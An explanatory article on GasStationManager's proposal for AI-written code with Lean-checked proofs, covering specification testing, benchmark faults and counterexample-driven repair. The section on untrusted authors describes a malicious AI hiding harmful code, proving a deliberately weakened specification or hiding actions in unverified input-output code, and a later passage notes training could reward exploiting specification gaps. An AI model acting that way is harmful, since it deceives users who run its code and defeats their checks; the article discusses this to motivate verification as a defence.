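# GasStationManager on AI-written code with proofs of correctness checked in Lean

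## The proposal: AI systems should prove that their code is correct

GasStationManager is the pseudonym of an independent researcher who wants AI systems to deliver computer programs together with mathematical proofs that the programs are correct. The proofs would be written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Their main text is the essay "A Proposal for Safe and Hallucination-free Coding AI", published on their blog on 4 November 2024. Since then, GasStationManager has pursued the idea in progress reports on the blog, brief posts on LessWrong (a web forum with many readers in AI safety) and the Lean community's Zulip chat, and has released several open-source tools.

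GasStationManager (2024) introduced the essay to Lean users in a chat thread, *A proposal for Safe and Hallucinatio-free coding AI*, describing it as a call for open-source collaboration. They believed the research agenda would eventually lead to coding AIs that are superhuman, safe and free of hallucination. They do not claim to be a Lean expert. Two weeks later, in *Progress Report #1* (2024), they admitted that they had underestimated the importance of robust proof checking because they lacked a deep understanding of Lean. Other Lean users have still taken up some of their ideas. Duve, in *Verified Dynamic Programming with Σ-types in Lean*, credits them with a general technique for proving the correctness of memoized programs, which store the answers to subproblems instead of recomputing them.

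### What Lean checks

Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by testing it on some inputs, but nobody can try every input, even for a function that takes two integers. A proof can cover every input at once because it is based on the program's text, not on individual runs. Leonardo de Moura, who began the Lean project in 2013 according to Lean (2026), told The Peterman Post that people can use Lean to write code, state properties of that code and prove them, all in one language.

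Take a function that returns the larger of two integers:

```lean
def larger (a b : Int) : Int :=
  if a ≥ b then a else b

theorem larger_correct (a b : Int) :
    larger a b ≥ a ∧ larger a b ≥ b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines are the program. The statement of the theorem, up to the sign `:=`, is the formal specification, which states precisely what the output must satisfy for every allowed input. Here the output must be at least `a`, at least `b`, and equal to one of the two. Without the last condition, a function that wrongly returned |a| + |b| would meet the specification, because that sum is never smaller than either number.

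The final two lines are the proof of correctness. The command `unfold` replaces the name `larger` with its definition, `split` separates the two branches of the `if`, and `omega` is an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic. In the branch where a ≥ b, the output is `a`, so the proof must show that a ≥ a, that a ≥ b, and that a equals a or b. The second statement is the branch's assumption, and the other two are trivial. The other branch works the same way with the roles exchanged. If the programmer had swapped the two outputs by mistake, the proof would have had to show b ≥ a from the assumption a ≥ b. That is false when a is 2 and b is 1, so there would be no proof for the kernel to accept.

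A programmer who has no proof yet can write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The file then compiles with a warning, but Lean has proved nothing about the function. This is useful during development but dangerous in a finished product, so anyone who accepts code because of its proof has to check for `sorry`.

A programmer can write the three conditions into the function's return type instead of stating a separate theorem. The function must then return an integer together with a proof that it satisfies them. Types that carry such conditions are called dependent types, and GasStationManager thinks they suit language models well. GasStationManager (2025) specified a game-search algorithm this way in March 2025, so any implementation that passed Lean's type checker was correct.

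### Two claims

In January 2025, in *Hallucination Detection and Recovery*, GasStationManager split the essay's argument into two "sub-theses". The first, about safety, is that formally verified code is desirable because it comes with strong guarantees. The second, about ability, is that feedback from Lean and similar systems can reduce hallucination and so make the models better programmers.

GasStationManager uses "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a model writing code that is syntactically valid but gives wrong outputs on hidden tests. Syntax errors do not count, since running the code exposes them at once. GasStationManager is concerned with confident logical mistakes in code that looks fine.

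GasStationManager describes two ways Lean might help. While working on a task, a model can use Lean's feedback to notice a mistake and recover from it. During training, a model could learn from a foundation of algorithms that come with correctness proofs, then move up to harder material. Further in the future, they expect models to improve through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. In *Provably-Correct Vibe Coding* (2025), GasStationManager recalled the essay's view that coding AIs would eventually need some such method to keep improving themselves, possibly one in the style of the self-taught game-playing program AlphaZero. They thought models still lacked a good way to search through possible programs.

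GasStationManager separates the safety claim from the ability claim for a good reason. For example, a model might write correct programs for 80 out of 100 tasks but prove only 10 of those programs correct. If better training raises the number of proofs to 60, the amount of verified code grows greatly, yet all 60 proofs may be for programs that were already correct, and the 20 wrong programs may be just as wrong as before. A rising score on a test that requires both code and proof is therefore evidence about safety, but little evidence that Lean has corrected any hallucinations.

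A specification can also help expose a bug even if no one finishes a proof. For example, a script can run the code on random inputs and check each output against the specification (property-based testing).

One of GasStationManager's early trials illustrates this distinction. In December 2024 they gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet a worked example of a memoized function with its proof, and asked it to do the same for a new function. The first attempt failed in a couple of places. GasStationManager then pasted Lean's error messages into the conversation, and reported that Sonnet fixed the errors and produced a correct proof. The reported errors were gaps in the proof, so the trial is better evidence that models can learn from Lean's messages than that they write better programs as a result.

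### Accepting code from an untrusted author

Lummis (2025), in *GSAI Seminar August 2025*, announced a talk that GasStationManager gave on 11 September 2025 to a seminar series on guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The talk's abstract is the plainest statement of the threat behind the safety claim. If an AI of superhuman intelligence ever had malicious intent towards humanity, its easiest and most damaging attack would be to write harmful code that looks ordinary and persuade people to run it.

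People already run a great deal of code that they have not read closely, and more and more of it comes from AI systems. Closer reading would not help much against this adversary, because a reviewer has to be about as clever as the author to find a flaw the author has hidden, and the AI is assumed to be far cleverer than any reviewer. Having a second AI review the code helps only if someone has a reason to trust that AI.

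A machine-checkable proof lets the reader rely on the proof checker instead of the author's good intentions. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, because the kernel only has to confirm that each step follows. Tegmark and Omohundro had made the same point in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where they argued that people could require even inscrutable AI systems to supply safety proofs, and could validate those proofs whether or not the systems were aligned. A brilliant and hostile AI could refuse to supply a proof or attack the checking software, but it could not make a false theorem follow from sound rules.

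An untrusted AI can, however, prove the wrong theorem. If it also writes the specification, it can leave out the clause that its code violates, as in the |a| + |b| example above. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) says that the verifier checks the answer and the human checks the question. GasStationManager had taken the same position in July 2025, when a member of the Lean chat pointed them to research on generating code, specification and documentation jointly. They broadly agreed with its goals but replied that, as someone motivated in large part by AI safety, they thought humans should "own" the specification, or at least be very much involved in creating it and take responsibility for it in the end.

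Lean user Shreyas Srinivas found a second gap within hours of the essay's announcement, objecting in GasStationManager's thread that two answers in the essay's FAQ were in tension. Useful programs nearly always do input and output, such as reading files, sending messages or changing databases. Proofs are easiest for pure functions, which only turn inputs into a result, as `larger` does. Lean separates the two kinds of code by marking functions that interact with the outside world with a special type, the IO monad.

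GasStationManager called this a fair point and gave what they called a partial answer. As they understood it, the purpose of the IO monad is to let the rest of the program be pure. They might trust the whole program if a machine has verified all the pure parts and the remainder is small enough for a person to check by hand.

That seems reasonable for ordinary bugs. It is weaker against the malicious author described in the seminar abstract, because deleting files and leaking data are input and output, and that code is left to human readers. An attacker would most want to hide something there, and the proof was supposed to replace human readers, who are weak reviewers. How much this matters depends on how much code is left unverified. Fifty lines that pass data between a file and a verified function are much easier to inspect than a whole program of fifty thousand lines.

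It also depends on how much of a program's actions proofs can cover. Butcher, in *A complete production webapp in Lean*, describes a working web application with a theorem that an access token without write permission cannot reach any tool that changes anything. This theorem limits what the program can do to the world, so it is closer to the kind of guarantee needed against the threat than a theorem about arithmetic. But Butcher chose particular properties to prove, and a hostile author would look for properties that had not been proved.

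### Would anyone ask for a proof?

Even if all of this works, people still have to want it, and in January 2025 GasStationManager was not confident that they would. The problem was that models were much worse at proving than at programming. *miniCodeProps*, a 2024 benchmark of 201 program specifications in Lean, tested only the narrower task of proving a given program correct, but still called it unclear whether AI provers could verify even relatively simple programs.

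Two companies could sell the imaginary model with 80 correct programs and 10 proofs as different products. One returns an answer to all 100 tasks, with no sign of which 20 are wrong. The other returns only the 10 programs it has proved correct. The second product is safer, but most customers would buy the first. GasStationManager feared that if models' ability to prove code correct stayed behind their ability to write it, there would "not be enough incentive to demand verified code", and people would choose the tool that claimed to solve more problems.

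Their answer was to work on the ability claim first. If feedback from Lean makes a model a better programmer, then a company that cares only about performance has a reason to adopt formal specifications, and verified code can follow. The incentives to build stronger coding AIs and safer ones would then align. This is a guess about markets, and GasStationManager offered no data for it, but it explains why much more of their later work is about catching wrong code than about proving correct code.

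The premise soon became dated. In July 2025 GasStationManager (2025) reported that Anthropic's models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had, with some human prompting, completed the game-search algorithm from the March post along with a full proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark reported that AI success at proving human-written code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write both the program and the proof from a human's specification, success was 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. The gap that GasStationManager worried about was therefore still wide in Lean, but it was closing. By the following summer, a programmer had published a post about AI-written proofs titled *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet 2026).

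Even with better provers, people may not ask for proofs, because someone still has to specify what the program should do. In a post published by Tweag (2026), a formal-methods specialist who had tried the approach on a small project found the models' ability to generate proofs very promising, but was not convinced that generating code under a tight specification is a good or efficient way to program, at least in its absolutist form. This was one person's single experiment, as the post stresses, but it points to a problem that the 2025 argument left out. A customer may decline verified code because the model cannot prove it correct or because writing the specification is more trouble than the guarantee is worth, and progress in theorem proving removes only the first reason.

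### Who supplies the data, and who profits

The other objections in the Lean chat were about the essay as a plan for a community. Srinivas thought it contained only what Lean users already knew and what researchers had been attempting in conference papers for three years. The published record supports this view. *Provably safe systems* had set out the argument about untrusted authors a year before, and *miniCodeProps* had already named an AI agent that outputs provably correct code as the ambitious goal of its field.

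GasStationManager immediately conceded the point and said they were not claiming novelty in that sense. They argued that the main obstacle was a shortage of data, and that open-source developers might need a community-wide effort to create it. The essay proposed getting examples through crowdsourcing and autoformalization, which means having an AI model translate ordinary problem descriptions into formal specifications. It came with a website for coding challenges and a small benchmark as a start. Srinivas replied that an essay that doesn't claim novelty should include a proper survey of existing work, including program synthesis that uses no AI.

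Some members questioned whether data was the obstacle. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had the impression that people were considering training on synthetic data, which he described as a "bonkers-sounding idea" of the kind that seems certain to fail but then works. Another member, Xiyu Zhai, doubted that a huge amount of data was needed.

Srinivas's sharpest objection was that companies that train and sell models gain far more financially than the people who create the training data, as artists had already found out. Srinivas argued that Lean users should therefore agree on compensation before producing datasets. Free access to the resulting models would not be enough, given what it costs to run them. The bare minimum would be a share of the revenue, for instance as guaranteed investment in mathematics and in research on proof assistants.

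GasStationManager suggested that contributors could choose a licence that forbids commercial use, and that separate bounties could pay those who wanted money. GasStationManager expected the most willing volunteers to be people who already cared about open-source coding AI. Srinivas was not persuaded, arguing that such people contribute to benefit themselves and their community, and that the previous two years had shown that the good faith of model owners guaranteed little.

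The reply does not really answer the objection, because a licence helps only if the companies respect it, and the proposed bounties had no funder. The problem also affects existing work as well as datasets that volunteers might create in future. Lean has more than 270,000 formalized theorems by over 750 contributors. GasStationManager saw models misremember the names of lemmas in Mathlib, the community's mathematical library, and thought this was probably because they had trained on an older version of it.

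## Writing, testing and collecting specifications

The essay's data comes from volunteers and language models, who have to turn ordinary programming problems into precise Lean statements, and a mistake in a statement undermines every proof built on it. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake. The verifier may certify a wrong program if the specification is too weak, as in the |a| + |b| example, or reject a correct one if the specification is too strong.

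A specification that is too weak is more dangerous to users than one that is too strong, because a wrong program can pass with a valid proof and no warning. If the specification is too strong, the problem is easier to notice because the proof fails even for a correct program. Lean cannot detect either mistake, because what the person wanted is written in English, if it is written down at all.

### Testing a specification without a program

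Many collections of programming problems come with test cases, which pair an input with its correct output. Programmers normally use them to test programs. In November 2024 GasStationManager released *FormalizeWithTest*, a proof of concept that uses the test cases to test specifications instead.

Its README gives the example of a function that takes two integers and returns their sum. One test case is "2 3 5", meaning that the inputs 2 and 3 should produce 5. A language model reads the description of the task and has to answer in a fixed format, which looks like this with the names changed:

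```lean
def plus (a b : Int) : Int := sorry
def isSum (a b out : Int) : Prop := a + b = out
theorem plus_correct (a b : Int) : isSum a b (plus a b) := sorry
```

The first line declares the function but leaves its body blank. The second states the property that should connect the inputs `a` and `b` to the output `out`. The third is the specification, which states that the output of `plus` always has this property. Its proof is also blank.

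Because the property is written on its own line, a script can insert the numbers from the test case. The script then tries to prove either `isSum 2 3 5`, which unfolds to 2 + 3 = 5, or its negation, `Not (isSum 2 3 5)`. Both are claims about particular numbers, so Lean's automatic tactics can often prove whichever is true. Nobody has to write `plus` or prove `plus_correct`, because the test case already supplies the output a correct program would return, 5.

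Suppose the model had misread the task and written `a * b = out`. The script would prove the negation, since 2 × 3 is not 5, and reject the specification. The test case "2 2 4" would have missed the mistake, since 2 × 2 and 2 + 2 are both 4, so it helps to have several test cases.

According to the README, a failed test case shows that the specification and the description differ. However, the language model also converts the test cases into Lean data, and an error in that conversion could also cause the failure.

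GasStationManager tried the method on 30 problems chosen at random from a public set of contest problems. All were easy, rated at most 1100 on the contest site Codeforces. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the specifications, using Lean's error messages to repair its syntax, and produced 17 without syntax errors. The script proved 10 of them compatible with their test cases and refuted 1. It could not decide the other 6, though it proved some of the test cases for 3 of them.

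GasStationManager's *Progress Report #2* concluded that the method was ready to produce datasets "of a pretty good size". Only a third of the problems had ended up with a specification that passed, but the six undecided cases may reflect weak proof automation more than bad specifications, since the script only tried a fixed list of tactics. The ten passes are hard to judge because the README does not state how many test cases each problem had, and matching two examples is much easier than matching fifty.

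*Autoformalization of Coding Problems* (GasStationManager, 2024) nevertheless gave a reason to trust a formalized coding problem that passes its test cases. A person can check a formalized mathematical theorem by searching for counterexamples, but a statement with no counterexamples may still be a different true theorem from the one intended. The solution to a coding problem is a function, and the wrong function is very unlikely to match the test cases by accident.

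This is a good argument about misreadings such as multiplication for addition, but it does not work for weak specifications. For example, the property `a + b = out ∨ out = 0` allows the output to be either the sum or zero. It passes every correct test case because it always allows the correct output, but a function that always returns 0 satisfies it too. Test cases that contain only right answers can expose a specification that rejects a right answer, but not one that also accepts wrong answers. GasStationManager had asked the model for complete specifications, and later acknowledged not having checked whether they were complete.

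Others in the same chat thread described different checks. Siddhartha Gadgil translated the formal statement back into English and asked a second model to compare it with the original, a method he found imperfect but mostly correct. Jason Rute listed several more from the research literature, including generating many translations and keeping the largest group that a prover can show to be equivalent to each other.

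### The election problem and the diagonal-moves problem

FVAPPS, a dataset of 4,715 problems from *Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025), contains many weak specifications. Dougherty and Mehta started from an existing collection of programming puzzles with Python solutions and tests. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote property-based tests for each puzzle in Python and then translated them into Lean theorems, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

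One of the puzzles is about buying an election. Each voter has a price, but will also vote for free once a certain number of other people do. The task is to find the lowest total cost of winning every vote. FVAPPS supplies four theorems about the answer:

- It is at least 0.
- It is at most the sum of all the prices.
- It is 0 if no voter needs anyone else to vote first.
- It is 0 for one particular electorate, a single voter who needs nobody else and whose price is 5.

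All four are true of a correct program, but also of a program that ignores its input and returns 0. That program fails a unit test in the dataset with three voters, whose prices are 5, 10 and 8 and who need 1, 2 and 2 others respectively. The expected answer is 8, because paying the third voter brings in the first, and those two bring in the second. In *Hallucination Detection on FVAPPS*, GasStationManager left it as an exercise to find a program that satisfies the theorems but fails the tests, and found similar gaps in a few other problems. Because the theorems came from property tests, GasStationManager thought they were perhaps never meant to be complete.

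Dougherty and Mehta did filter their data. For 2,089 problems, Sonnet also produced a Lean solution that passed simple unit tests. For 1,083 of these, Plausible, Lean's library for property-based testing, then found no input on which the solution violated a theorem. This filter can only remove theorems that are false of the solution. Like FormalizeWithTest, it can't detect theorems that are too weak, because a correct solution satisfies those too.

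GasStationManager had a different complaint, that the filter requires a working solution and so keeps only problems that Sonnet 3.5 could already solve, which are the least useful for studying a model's mistakes. Inserting the test values directly into the theorems, as FormalizeWithTest does, would not require a solution and could allow harder problems.

Another FVAPPS puzzle has the opposite fault. A walker starts at (0, 0) on a grid and must reach the point (n, m) in exactly k moves, making as many diagonal moves as possible. The description limits n and m to positive integers, but one of the theorems requires the program to give the same answer for (n, m), (−n, m), (n, −m) and (−n, −m). GPT-4o's program failed it at the point (−1, 1). Unit tests showed that the program was wrong for other reasons, but GasStationManager did not consider this failure the program's fault. A program could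 answer every valid query correctly and still violate the theorem because its author had not considered negative coordinates.

This puzzle was among the 1,083 that passed the filter, presumably because Sonnet's own solution happened to treat positive and negative coordinates alike. Inserting test values would not have exposed the fault either, because the theorem compares the program's answers at four points and the tests supply answers only for positive coordinates.

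GasStationManager saw three possible repairs: restrict the theorem to positive inputs, change the description to allow negative inputs and add matching unit tests, or delete the theorem. Deleting it would allow the program to do something surprising with a negative number without breaking any rule. The first two repairs require deciding what the function is for, which no test in the dataset can determine.

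They also suggested writing specifications in layers, starting with simple properties like those in FVAPPS and adding harder ones until the specification is complete. Plausible can run the simple properties directly, and they catch crude errors. GasStationManager expected the early layers to be easier to prove, so a model could make progress before attempting the full proof. This seems sensible, but the user's guarantee covers only the layers that have been proved, and the four election theorems are only a first layer.

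### The Arena and the benchmark

GasStationManager also collects specifications from people. On the essay's companion website, Code with Proofs: the Arena, users post coding challenges with formal specifications in Lean, and others submit programs with proofs for Lean to check. GasStationManager wants to share the resulting data for training. In December 2024 they added ten specifications from the FormalizeWithTest trial as challenges 38 to 47, so the automatic method was already supplying a fair share of the site's problems.

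In July 2025 GasStationManager announced a demo app in which an AI agent tries to write a program and its proof. The user supplies the specification or takes one from the Arena. A feature that would write the specification from an English description and a set of tests was still listed as upcoming.

CodeProofBenchmark, which they released with the original essay, is much smaller than FVAPPS. It has 24 problems, most of them simple functions on numbers and lists. Each has an English description, the function's name and types, and usually one or two theorems. A separate file contains solutions with proofs. For example, one problem asks for the smallest factor of a number `a`, other than 1. The first theorem states that the answer divides `a` and is greater than 1, and the second that no smaller number greater than 1 divides `a`. Together the theorems determine the answer for every input without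 showing how to compute it.

Even in this small set, some specifications are weaker than others. The one for the greatest common divisor of two natural numbers applies only when the first number is greater than 0. Some condition is necessary because every number divides 0, so 0 and 0 have no greatest common divisor. But this condition also excludes 0 and 5, whose greatest common divisor is 5. A program that returned 7 whenever its first input was 0 would satisfy both theorems.

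Another problem asks for a function that keeps only the list elements that pass a given test. Its specification requires the result to equal that of `List.filter`, the library function that already does this. A model can call `List.filter` and finish the proof in one step, which teaches it little. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes such specifications as leaking the implementation.

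It is less clear whether these faults matter for training. In the chat thread on autoformalization, GasStationManager mentioned David Silver's argument that formalized problems can be useful training data even if they do not match the originals. Silver worked on AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. Thomas Zhu agreed with the argument. As he understood it, AlphaProof tried about 100 formalizations of each problem, turning a million informal problems into 100 million formal ones. Zhu thought accuracy begins to matter when people build benchmarks.

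This is plausible for a theorem prover, because a proof can be correct even if it proves the wrong theorem. But a coding model also chooses the program. On the election problem, it could earn full marks with a program that returns 0, and rewarding that in training would teach it to look for gaps in specifications. So GasStationManager's plan probably needs more faithful data than AlphaProof did.

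### Faults in hand-written specifications

One response to FVAPPS is to have experts write the specifications. Thakur and colleagues did this for CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems, to close loopholes such as the program that always returns zero. Each specification took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 for colleagues to review. *VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, has 189 problems with manually curated specifications.

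In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on Ilya Sergey's blog Proofs and Intuitions, Feng and Sergey (2026) tested both benchmarks for weak specifications. For each test case, they checked that the specification allows the input and accepts the expected output. FormalizeWithTest does much the same as the second check, but with proofs instead of random tests. Feng and Sergey also checked that the specification rejects every other output, which FormalizeWithTest does not do.

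In the addition example, the script would keep the inputs 2 and 3 and try outputs other than 5. It would flag the faulty property `a + b = out ∨ out = 0` because that property accepts 0. Plausible cannot try every integer, but it only needs to find one wrong output that the specification accepts.

Random outputs are often useless for this. One CLEVER problem asks for a number in binary with the letters "db" at both ends, so that 0 becomes "db0db". A random string would almost never have those ends, so any sensible specification would reject it. Feng and Sergey also made small changes to the correct output, such as adding 1 to a number or altering one character. They found that the specification also accepts "db/db". The specification converts each character to a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". The code of "/" is one lower, and subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at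 0 instead of going negative, so "/" counts as a zero.

The tests flagged 13 of 188 VERINA problems and 18 of 104 CLEVER problems, or about 10% of the total. The rate for CLEVER alone was 17%. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 11% because it divides the 18 faults by all 161 CLEVER problems, but only 104 converted cleanly enough to test, according to the blog post. One of the 18 faults was in a reference program, not a specification. Both benchmark teams acknowledged the faults, and VERINA's team had fixed nearly all of theirs by May 2026.

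A careful reader can easily miss a fault in a specification, as one VERINA task shows. The task is to find the last position of a given number in a sorted array, or return −1 if the number is absent. The specification has one rule for outputs of 0 or more and another for −1. It has no rule for −2, so a program may return −2 for any input. It also accepts position 0 as the result of searching for 0 in an empty array, because Lean's lookup returns a default value of 0 when the position does not exist. Requiring the output to be at least −1 and less than the array's length fixes both problems.

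Testing was also much faster than proving. Feng, Kurin and colleagues found the 13 VERINA faults in 9 minutes of testing. Checking specifications for equivalence with an AI prover took about 8 hours, but helped find three more.

The check for other outputs works only if a task has exactly one right answer. If a function may return any shortest route, for example, a good specification accepts several outputs, and the check wrongly flags it. For such tasks, Feng and Sergey propose a looser check, such as whether any two accepted outputs are equivalent in a sense the user defines. The method also can't find an excessive restriction that all the test cases happen to satisfy. Feng, Kurin and colleagues found three such errors in specifications that their own system had written.

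### How often models write faithful specifications

Agarwal and colleagues measured how well language models write specifications. Their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 problems from Codeforces. For each problem, the model must write a specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, that states which inputs are legal and which outputs are correct for them. Hidden tests check that the specification accepts legal inputs and correct outputs and rejects illegal inputs and wrong outputs.

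The wrong outputs came mostly from Codeforces "hacks", in which contestants design inputs to break each other's programs. A successful hack yields a legal input and a plausible but incorrect answer, which FormalizeWithTest lacked. Each problem had more than 200 tests on average. Agarwal and colleagues converted the tests from text, and accepted a conversion only if a second program could turn the data back into exactly the original text.

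| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5% on the full test, partly because much of what they wrote did not compile.

The difference between the two columns shows what positive test cases miss. About a quarter of the GPT-5.3 Codex specifications that accepted every legitimate case also accepted an illegal input or a wrong output. At that rate, two or three of the ten specifications that passed GasStationManager's trial would have been faulty. This is only a rough estimate, because the problems, the model and the language were all different.

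These models could often write a program even when they failed to specify correctly what it should do. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification, and found that it could solve 153 of them in Python. The model was also poor at judging its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that compiled but were wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about checks like Gadgil's, in which one model decides whether two statements mean the same thing, and it supports GasStationManager's view that humans should take responsibility for the specification.

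Feng, Kurin and colleagues report a far better result for their own system, which uses a language model to write specifications and property-based testing to check them. An AI prover compared each of its 188 specifications for VERINA problems with the benchmark's own version, and the researchers examined the disagreements by hand. They judged only 5 specifications to be at fault. However, VERINA's tasks are generally simpler than contest problems, and contestants' hacks might have exposed more errors. The model also wrote its own test cases, so the tests could repeat its misunderstanding of a task. FormalizeWithTest is safer in this respect because its test cases came with the problems.

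*VerusEval* (2026) argues against relying on test cases at all, because they cover only a sample of a program's behaviour. It uses Verus to try to prove that a model's specification is neither weaker nor stronger than a reference specification, and applies this check to 13,716 model outputs across 762 tasks. Such a proof covers every input, but the reference has to be correct. When Feng, Kurin and colleagues compared their specifications with VERINA's reference specifications, 38 were not equivalent, and in 16 of those cases the mistake was in the reference.

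## Finding errors in AI-written code before proving it

GasStationManager thinks a model should test its program against the specification before trying to prove it correct. If a proof attempt fails, the program may be wrong, or the model may be bad at proofs, as most models were in early 2025. If the specification is right, a single counterexample (an input for which the program's output violates the specification) shows that the program is wrong. Northeastern University gives its students a similar reason in course notes: someone stuck on a proof cannot easily tell whether they lack the skill or the theorem is false.

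In January 2025 GasStationManager divided the work into three steps: recognise that the code is wrong, locate the error, and correct it. The first step lets a model stop looking for a proof and work on a repair instead. The experiments were small, often with a single program, and used models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have since surpassed.

The models usually used LeanTool, a utility by GasStationManager that lets a language model run Lean code and read the result. Models often got Lean's syntax wrong because the language had changed quickly, according to the *LeanTool* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. LeanTool returns the error messages so that the model can try again. If the code contains `sorry`, LeanTool also extracts the goal, which is the statement that still needs a proof there. GasStationManager wrote separate scripts for the random tests and released them as WakingUp.

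### The vote problem

GasStationManager first needed a program that looked right but was wrong. They gave the ten problems that had passed FormalizeWithTest, without the specifications, to Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3. They then set aside the problems that every model solved and those on which no model wrote valid Lean. This left one problem, on which DeepSeek had failed one of four hidden test cases.

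In this problem, x people will vote up, y people will vote down, and another z people will vote in an unknown direction. The program should return "+" if the upvotes are certain to win, "-" if the downvotes are, "0" if a tie is certain, and "?" otherwise. Without its intermediate names, DeepSeek's program came down to this:

```lean
if x > y + z then "+"
else if y > x + z then "-"
else if x == y && x + z == y + z then "0"
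else "?"
```

The first two conditions are right. The third compares the two sides' lowest possible counts and then their highest, but the two sides cannot both receive all z unknown votes. The second comparison is also redundant, because x + z always equals y + z when x equals y. So the program returns a tie whenever the known votes are equal. On the input 0 0 1, there are no known votes and one unknown vote, which will decide the result. The right answer is "?", but the program returned "0".

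This was the hidden test that DeepSeek had failed. GasStationManager did not reveal it and looked for counterexamples using only the specification. Plausible could not check this directly, because the specification contains conditions on every possible split of the unknown votes. GasStationManager's script therefore used Plausible only to generate inputs. It ran the program on each input, then used the proof tactics from FormalizeWithTest to try to prove the output right or wrong. Of the 100 outputs, the tactics proved 83 right and 17 wrong.

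GasStationManager gave DeepSeek the specification, its original program and the 17 failures. DeepSeek correctly changed the third condition to x = y and z = 0. Its explanation was that the old condition checked only the extremes and ignored the splits in between, but this doesn't fit its own example of 1 1 1, where a single unknown vote leaves no splits in between.

GasStationManager also asked DeepSeek to review the original program without showing it the failures, and suggested trying some inputs. DeepSeek had the specification but remained confident that the program was correct. It argued that if x = y, then x + k = y + (z − k), where k is the number of unknown voters who vote up. For the input 0 0 1 and k = 0, this equation becomes 0 = 1. DeepSeek finished by restating the correctness theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, which it left as an exercise.

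This comparison supports the claim that Lean can make models better programmers, since DeepSeek had the specification both times but repaired the program only after seeing counterexamples. The comparison covers only one model and one problem, though GPT-4o later made the same mistake in another run and also repaired it after seeing counterexamples. A person who supplied the right answer for 0 0 1 might have helped just as much, but with the specification, a script could find the failing inputs without anyone working out the answers.

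### Two more repairs

In a follow-up, GasStationManager tried a problem that asks for a table with n rows and n columns whose rows and columns each add up to k. Sonnet 3.5's code put part of each row's total on the diagonal and the rest in the last column, which made that column's total too large. For n = 4 and k = 3, the first three rows were 0, 0, 0, 3 and the last row was all zeros, so the last column added up to 9. The test script skipped 32 of 100 random inputs because they broke the rule that n and k must be at least 1. The code was right on 31 of the other 68 inputs and wrong on 37.

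After seeing the failures, Sonnet wrote a correct program that puts two numbers adding up to k in each row, shifting them one place from each row to the next. GasStationManager had not thought of this solution. The specification accepts any valid table, but a comparison with one stored answer would have rejected this one.

The number of failures is a poor measure of how wrong a program is. Sonnet's first program was wrong for every table with three or more rows, because the last row never added up to k. The 31 correct outputs must have come from tables with one or two rows, so the script evidently drew mostly small numbers. Small numbers also made the error in the vote problem easier to find. If the script had drawn x, y and z evenly from the allowed range of 0 to 100, only about 1% of inputs would have exposed the error, instead of 17%. An error that appears only for large inputs would be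 much harder to catch with this script.

In another problem, the program is given a number a and a prime p, and must find a number x such that a × x leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. GPT-4o chose a standard method but misused a library function. Plausible found the counterexample a = 13 and p = 5, for which the program returned an x that left a remainder of 4. An answer of 7 would have worked, since 13 × 7 is 91, which leaves a remainder of 1. GPT-4o acknowledged the failure and tried several ideas in Lean, but could not repair the program.

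GasStationManager then passed the program and the counterexample to other models. Given a longer prompt about debugging, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept GPT-4o's method and corrected the library calls. OpenAI's o3-mini produced a correct program in a best-of-three trial by switching to a different formula. GasStationManager had worried that a new model might solve the problem from scratch, and o3-mini's answer looks more like a new solution than a debugged one. They also admitted using the test cases, which were supposed to stay hidden, to choose the best of the three attempts.

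### Detection on FVAPPS

In February 2025 GasStationManager tried the method on a larger scale with FVAPPS, whose specifications are often incomplete but easy for Plausible to check. Of the 1,083 problems that passed the dataset's filter, 869 came with unit tests. GasStationManager used the unit tests to find wrong programs, then checked whether Plausible could find counterexamples for those programs without the tests. GasStationManager stopped the GPT-4o run early because of rising costs, and the DeepSeek run because of slow execution.

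| Model | Problems processed | Valid syntax, wrong output | Wrong programs tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 391 | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 783 | 65 | 58 | 29 |

The script flagged 62% of GPT-4o's wrong programs and half of the DeepSeek programs it tested. In one clear success, it caught an error in a program for calculating how long a road repair takes when good and bad weather alternate. For a road of length 1, with one good day followed by one bad day, GPT-4o's program returned two days, but a theorem in the specification requires the answer to be one. In another case, a DeepSeek program crashed during the tests because it read past the end of a list.

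These percentages are not exact detection rates, because one of GPT-4o's 37 flags came from the diagonal-moves problem, where the theorem is so strict that even a correct program could have failed it.

Weak specifications cause the opposite problem by letting wrong programs pass. One task asks for the length of the longest subsequence that appears in only one of several strings, or −1 if there is none. For "aaa", "aaa" and "aa" the answer is −1, but DeepSeek's program treated the two identical strings as one and returned 3. The specification requires the result to be −1 or at least 0, and no greater than the length of the longest string. It fixes the exact answer only for a list with one string. Since 3 meets these requirements, no amount of testing against them would expose the error.

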